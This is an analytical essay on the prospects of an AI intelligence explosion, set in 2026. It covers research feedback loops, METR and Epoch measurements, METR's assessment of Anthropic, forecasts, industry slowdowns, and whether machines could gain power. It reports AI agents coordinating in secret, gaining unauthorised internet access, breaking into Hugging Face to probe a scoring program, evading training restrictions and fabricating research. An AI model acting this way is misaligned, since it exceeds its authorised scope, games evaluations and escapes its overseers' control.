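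AI research is closer to programming because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the model learns faster. The loop might therefore have enough data even if other fields don't. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could become much better at AI research tests without improving much at other economically valuable work.

The loop also needs a reliable way to tell improvements from failures. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a model, 100 of which would help. A test that passes every good change and 5% of the bad ones would approve 100 good changes and 45 bad ones. Once the easy improvements are gone, only 10 in 1,000 proposals might help, and the same test would approve 10 good changes and about 50 bad ones.

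People can catch some of these mistakes, but they can't check the work of millions of AI researchers or judge work they don't understand. Automated graders also make mistakes. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that automated reviewers judged papers written by AI agents more favourably than human reviewers did, and that agents had fabricated a substantial amount of their work.

AI systems under strong pressure to score well may also attack the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity exercises to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended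 to find out how the scoring program worked.

Some results are much easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof even if no one understands it, provided the checking program has no bugs. It can also measure whether a new algorithm runs faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest using open-ended goals such as scientific progress to grade broader abilities, but successes would be so rare that feedback would be slow and noisy. They consider a practical test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

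### Results that take time

Adding researchers doesn't help when they all have to wait for the same result. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments, each lasting a day and depending on the result of the one before. Even a million researchers would need 100 days, although more intelligent researchers might need only 20 experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that the research equation leaves out this limit and implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

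Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes ways of dividing up research as a technology that can improve. For example, Anthropic's agent teams let one project productively use more compute at once. In the past, such methods probably improved fast enough that a lack of researchers and equipment was the bigger problem. If automation suddenly supplied millions of researchers, dividing up the work could become the main difficulty.

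Developers can reduce training time by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Neither shortens laboratory work, and nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to avoid that work. The need for physical experiments therefore slows chip manufacturing and medicine much more than software. But Genewein and colleagues warn that software progress would slow too if AI systems can form new concepts only by interacting with the physical world.

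### General arguments against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop growth. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement.

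Thorstad also argues that defenders have not provided the evidence they need. Chalmers, for example, suggests that small differences in ability can have huge effects, because Turing designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. But one success at the start of a new field doesn't show that every later increase in intelligence will produce another increase at least as large.

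Thorstad challenges the assumption, which Good never defended, that successive improvements stay large and arrive quickly. Defenders accept most of his reasons but think they would slow progress less than he expects. For example, progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find if returns to research exceed 1. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* agrees that progress can't become infinite, so the dispute is partly about how far away the limits are. The chess example depends on measuring ability in Elo points rather than odds of winning.

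Thorstad's point about evidence is harder to answer. Published estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1, so they give weak support to any confident forecast about whether an explosion will happen.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural processes that seem to grow exponentially always turn out to follow an S-curve, which levels off. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the matching exponential, too little to notice. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below and can grow only tenfold more. Modis places the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve at about this point, so he expects roughly tenfold further growth, while Kurzweil expects billionfold growth.

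He also thought several trends were already slowing, such as growth in the number of internet users. The International Telecommunication Union's count of users has more than doubled since then. Earlier, in 2002, he fitted an S-curve to lists of milestones since the Big Bang and concluded that the rate of change was already at its peak. That result depends heavily on which events count as milestones.

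Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This has happened in computing so far, but that doesn't guarantee another successor. Modis's argument is a good objection to extending a trend to 2100 without knowing what will sustain it. It is a weaker objection to Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion could follow an S-curve with a very high ceiling. If AI software could become at most a million times more efficient, and its efficiency initially doubled every six months, its S-curve would stay within 10% of an exponential for more than eight years.

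In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because building useful products and getting people to adopt them is slower than improving AI methods. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to reorganise the whole production process around it. Hospitals and other safety-critical organisations adopt new systems cautiously, and many organisations depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that machines could have far more of than people.

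The main reply is that AI research can speed up without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. AI companies understand their own work and have a strong incentive to automate it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% in 16 months. Writing code is only part of research, but AI was adopted for it far faster than electricity was adopted.

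Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing when applied outside AI companies. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still need to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations. *State of play of AI progress*, from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that AI will become far more reliable at many tasks, while software work still faces largely the same constraints. Software progress could therefore accelerate dramatically while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

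### Can current methods reach human level?

Some researchers think today's methods will never produce AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Genewein and colleagues agree that making text-predicting models larger would not be enough. Some of these models' faults may come from training on huge collections of existing data. For example, models may present guesses as facts partly because the data doesn't label how certain each statement is.

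Results from 2026 have weakened the claim that current methods can only repeat what people already know. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. But mathematics provides unusually clear feedback, and a system can excel at it without being able to do most of what a typical person can. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Continual learning also remains unsolved.

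The claim is also getting harder to test because developers keep changing the methods, adding training by trial and error, extra computation for reasoning, and tools such as web search. Genewein and colleagues think this gradual development might lead to AGI but can't rule out that some faults will require a major change. If LeCun is right, someone has to invent a different method first, which would delay an explosion. But researchers have more than seventy years left this century to find that method, and they would have increasingly capable AI tools to help them.

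### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, some AI companies slowed their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

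In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

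These pauses show that companies will stop valuable work after serious incidents, but not that they would accept a long slowdown. Stopping all work for two weeks every year would take up only about 4% of the available time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). That commitment didn't bind either company to a slower pace, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

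Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory that military and economic rivalry favours states that adopt powerful technologies, even if those technologies don't improve people's lives. They also warn that strict rules in one country could drive AI development to another. In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

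Governments could reduce the pressure by making rules that bind every competitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, developing ways to check that companies and countries comply, and preparing to pause automated AI research in particular data centres. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

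A temporary slowdown would delay the outcome Kurzweil forecasts but might not prevent it. Under Carlsmith's central estimate, if the world stopped adding AI chips for ten years and then returned to growth of 2.6 times a year, machines would match the computing capacity of all brains in about 2042 instead of 2032. To keep machines from reaching that capacity before 2100, governments would have to hold growth below about 9% a year for the rest of the century.

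## What has been measured so far, and what forecasters expect

A deliberate slowdown would matter most if AI had already begun to speed up its own development. By November 2026, there was fairly good evidence that this was happening at one company, Anthropic, although outsiders could check only part of it. Tests of AI systems show how quickly the systems improve, but researchers need data from inside the companies to find out why.

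### Time horizons

METR gives AI systems tasks, many of them in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people took to complete it. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each system's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If that length is one hour, the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may need only minutes.

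METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT‑4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT‑5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

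Time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, the January update added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, which made the estimated growth much faster. Chan and colleagues give a doubling time of about three months since 2024. The forum post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Companies can increase this kind of training very quickly only while it is a small part of the total.

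Chan and colleagues mention that if the recent trend continues, AI systems would be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. This result depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, that length would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months, about ten months if it doubled every four months, and about four years if it doubled every three months.

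Doubling the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the usual assumption that it does and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT‑4's horizon lies in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so some of the early growth in horizons comes from the choice of scale. That choice doesn't explain the growth from 30 minutes to many hours.

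In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this from tests of publicly available models, and its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

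These weaknesses matter for the feedback loop, because deciding what to test and which direction to pursue takes the same kind of judgement.

### Epoch's capabilities index

Time horizons depend on one organisation's choice of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests made by different people. Few AI systems have taken all of the same tests, so Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates how hard each test is and how able each system is. A system gets more credit for doing well on a hard test than on an easy one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

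According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT‑4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. GPT‑5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the latest 17 points took thirteen months. This is close to that 15-point annual rate, so there is no clear further acceleration among public models.

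Steady growth on this index still reflects exponential growth in the inputs to AI. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, we would therefore expect the index to rise about 15 points a year. During an intelligence explosion, the index would rise at an increasing rate.

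### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies supply most of the public information about how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's software stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

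All the figures in the following table come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Reported figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Lines of code measure quantity, and the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
| Anthropic | AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
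| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat people at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025 | These are separate decisions, not whole projects |
| Anthropic | Staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive | People are poor judges of this |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months | It shows how much OpenAI used the models, not how much they helped |

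In Anthropic's terms, Claude "leads" the 26% of work in the second row. If people did the other 74% at their old pace, total output would be 1.35 times as large, which is well short of double. Any greater speedup has to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

We have good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues mention, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

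OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI both defined the milestone and judged whether it had reached it, so the claim is best read as a description of how the company now works.

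### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the speed of its progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97.

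METR (2026) had earlier judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that such risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

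METR also investigated the acceleration itself, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

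METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It drew on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

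METR could look at Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Earlier in 2026, Todd had thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. He wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

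Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. So Anthropic could still have been right that AI had not doubled its progress, even if METR was right about the total acceleration.

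Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the whole company had worked 12 times as fast, it would have made a year's progress at the old pace in a month.

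The result also depends on the models included. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look larger, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' models. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

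Unreleased models explain part of the difference between this finding and the steady growth of public scores. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

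Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

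METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Staff also told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR thus found that AI strongly boosted research, but it did not find the closed loop that Good described, in which machines do all the work.

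### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can double the speed of research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration from a product of three numbers:

**returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1**

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have both grown about threefold a year. They set the last term at 6.5, because a model gains 6.5 points on Epoch's index when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

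Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

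The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would exceed it. But they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If productivity only doubled over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of efficiency growth. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, given OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute spent on coding models. That would raise the threshold.

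They still think the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they think it is getting stronger, because the step from GPT‑4 to GPT‑5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT‑1 to GPT‑2. Their averages over almost two years could hide a much larger effect from the newest models. METR's later assessment of Anthropic fits their view that the feedback is strengthening, but it does not measure the gain per point.

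Cunningham and colleagues also explain that the condition could hold for a while and then fail, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of an AI system. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed by rewriting it to use the rest. After that, progress depends on the parts AI can't improve. The researchers expect such "growth spurts" first in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and later in work such as designing new kinds of models.

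They also mention obstacles outside the laboratory. Economic growth may be too slow to pay for ever larger investments in compute. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Chan and colleagues put more weight on what would happen after full automation. Their paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily token total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

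The estimate allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, so the workforce could number from 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that a model's eight-hour run is worth a day of an expert's work. If both assumptions hold, even the low figure would be an enormous increase over the thousands of researchers AI companies now employ.

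Software improvements would then enlarge this workforce further. At the current pace, Chan and colleagues expect it to grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. They also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had only a tenth of their present researchers, which suggests that a much larger workforce could speed it up.

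This reasoning depends on the returns to research staying above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of the three extend well below 1. They describe the evidence as preliminary and partly indirect.

Chan and colleagues cite the calculation by Cunningham's team and agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They call for urgent preparation because governments could not make policy quickly enough once an explosion had begun. For example, they want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research is automated, and to have emergency plans ready. A government could reasonably take that advice even if it thought an explosion unlikely.

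The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the tests show what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that test designers favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

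If Naam is right, forecasts that extend time horizons to tasks lasting months or years are much too optimistic. His argument is weaker against METR's findings about Anthropic, because he uses little or no data from the company, which has not released the kind of detail that OpenAI has. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which Naam expects AI to do best. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks and still be much less useful for everything else.

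### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. The earliest well-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes one way events could unfold. It was not a prediction the whole group shared, and members have since revised their own dates more than once. Zvi Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

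Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, has almost 2,000 forecasters on its main AGI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on other questions) and surveyed them in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a study for AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its answers are the oldest of the three, dating from late 2023.

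| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (scenario) | AI does the coding in AI research as well as the best human programmers, only faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | An AI system can build its own successor without human help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
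| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a long Turing test that includes images and sound, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on exams and programming problems | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, by task | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
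| AI Impacts, by occupation | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2116 |

A system could meet the conditions of the first Metaculus question and still be unable to do most jobs, so that date could pass without anything close to AGI. The second question is harder and includes a robotics task, so a system that did all office work brilliantly might fail it. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work but sets a much higher standard for everything else. So some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definitions rather than from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

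The two dates from AI Impacts are harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations was 69 years later. The researchers' expectations also changed quickly, as the median date for tasks had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Large groups of experts evidently don't have stable views about these dates, so a difference of ten or twenty years between surveys doesn't mean much.

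The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which implies about a 20% chance of no AGI this century. Half of the 80% falls by 2050, so the experts' chance of AGI by then is roughly 40%.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The oldest forecasts were too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, when machines were superhuman at chess and Go but not in general. His wider range ends in 2030, so it was still open in late 2026.

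The main dates Kurzweil predicted are still in the future. He expects a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and to demonstrate this by passing a demanding version of the Turing test. He has a public bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. One of his hardware predictions, the price of computing power equal to one human brain, has already proved too optimistic. The 2029 date no longer looks extreme, because it falls between the two Metaculus dates.

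More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially too cautious. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

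In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Points on the Epoch index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a company that gains points twice as fast has roughly doubled the growth rate of its effective compute. By October 2026, Anthropic may therefore have been about halfway to the tripling that both groups considered unlikely. However, the forecast was about the whole field, and the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers.

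These two records are compatible. Good and Vinge were too optimistic about general intelligence, while recent forecasters have been too cautious about tests and research on tasks that are easy to check. If judgement and continual learning prove much harder to automate, AI could keep beating the recent forecasts for years and still be late in reaching the general intelligence Good predicted.

### Disagreement about what follows

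Most of these forecasters expect human-level AI this century. Even the panel that puts it around 2050 gives it an 80% chance by 2100. They disagree more about how long AI would then take to far surpass people. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected a slower change, with a median answer of a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within thirty years of reaching human level.

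Machines may far exceed people this century even if the slower view is right. If they reach the human level in 2047 and take thirty more years to far exceed it, they will do so in 2077. Suppose instead that machines match the total thinking of all people only in 2050, and that no intelligence explosion ever happens. If their computing capacity then grew by 10% a year, they would have more than 100 times the capacity of all human brains by 2100. If it grew by 50% a year, the long-run growth rate of computing per dollar, they would have about 600 million times as much.

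## Whether greater intelligence would mean a mostly non-biological civilisation

A civilisation could be mostly non-biological in its thinking, in its production, or in who holds power. If machines had 600 million times the computing capacity of all human brains, they would probably do almost all of the world's thinking, but that would not determine who owned them, who decided what they worked on, or whether they built anything.

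### Thinking, output and power

| Machines have most of the | How one could measure it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Their share of all useful mental work | Enough hardware, with software at the human level |
| Output | The share of goods and services made without human labour | Machines that can also run mines, factories and building sites |
| Power | Whether people can still change what the machines do | Control of property, law or force that people can't take back |

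A civilisation's thinking and output could be mostly non-biological while people still held the power. Engines already do far more physical work than human muscles without owning anything, and scientists do much of a country's most difficult thinking without governing it. The same would be true of machines if, in 2080, they did 99.9% of the thinking and ran every factory, but people owned all the companies and elected governments could switch the machines off.

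Machines could also gain power while people still did most of the world's thinking. For example, a few AI systems would be very powerful if a government gave them control of its weapons and communications and could no longer override them.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly separates thinking from output. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. People outside would soon be unable to follow what the machines were doing, but their own surroundings might hardly change. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers and compete with people for resources. Hutter considers only the outward kind a threat to people. He notes that computing is growing in both ways, as engineers make chips faster and companies buy more of them.

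Intelligence still matters for power. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A court or a parliament can restrain a government because its members understand roughly what the government is doing. If one side had millions of superhuman advisers, the other might no longer understand what it was doing. That side could be a state, a company or a small group with secret access to the best systems, so greater machine intelligence could give more power to a few people. Machines themselves would gain power only if people also lost control of them.

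### The postbiological argument

An older argument, made by Hans Moravec in the 1980s and 1990s, holds that biological intelligence is a brief stage that machines naturally bring to an end. Kurzweil's opening chapter, on The Kurzweil Library, quotes him describing the robots of the 2040s as our "evolutionary heirs", which would learn our skills and share our values. Kurzweil compares the speeds of biological and technological evolution. He writes that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, or about a thousandth of a cubic inch per century.

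The historian of science Steven Dick reasons that any civilisation able to improve its own intelligence will do so, so alien civilisations much older than ours have probably left biology behind. The astronomer Martin Rees expects machines to replace a species very soon, by cosmic standards, after it first develops advanced technology. If a biological civilisation lasts a thousand years and its machines last a billion, an astronomer who discovers it at a random moment has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in its biological stage.

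This calculation assumes that machines take over and then survive for a billion years, and nobody has observed another civilisation against which to check that assumption. It also provides very little evidence about the twenty-first century, because even if the biological stage lasted ten thousand years, the chance of finding a civilisation in that stage would still be only one in 100,000.

The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because animals reproduce on their own, whereas an AI system multiplies only if somebody pays for another copy. Whether machines spread through the economy therefore depends on what they cost and what they earn.

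### Workers that can be manufactured

Today, investors can build factories much faster than populations can supply workers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled what would happen if this limit disappeared. His simplest model uses a standard equation for output:

**Y = A L^α K^β M^γ**

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. If investors double K and M but the workforce stays the same, output rises by 43%. Once machines can do human jobs, investors can also increase labour by buying more machines. Doubling L, K and M together raises output by 71%. The increase is less than 100% because Hanson assumes diminishing returns, to keep growth from becoming super-exponential.

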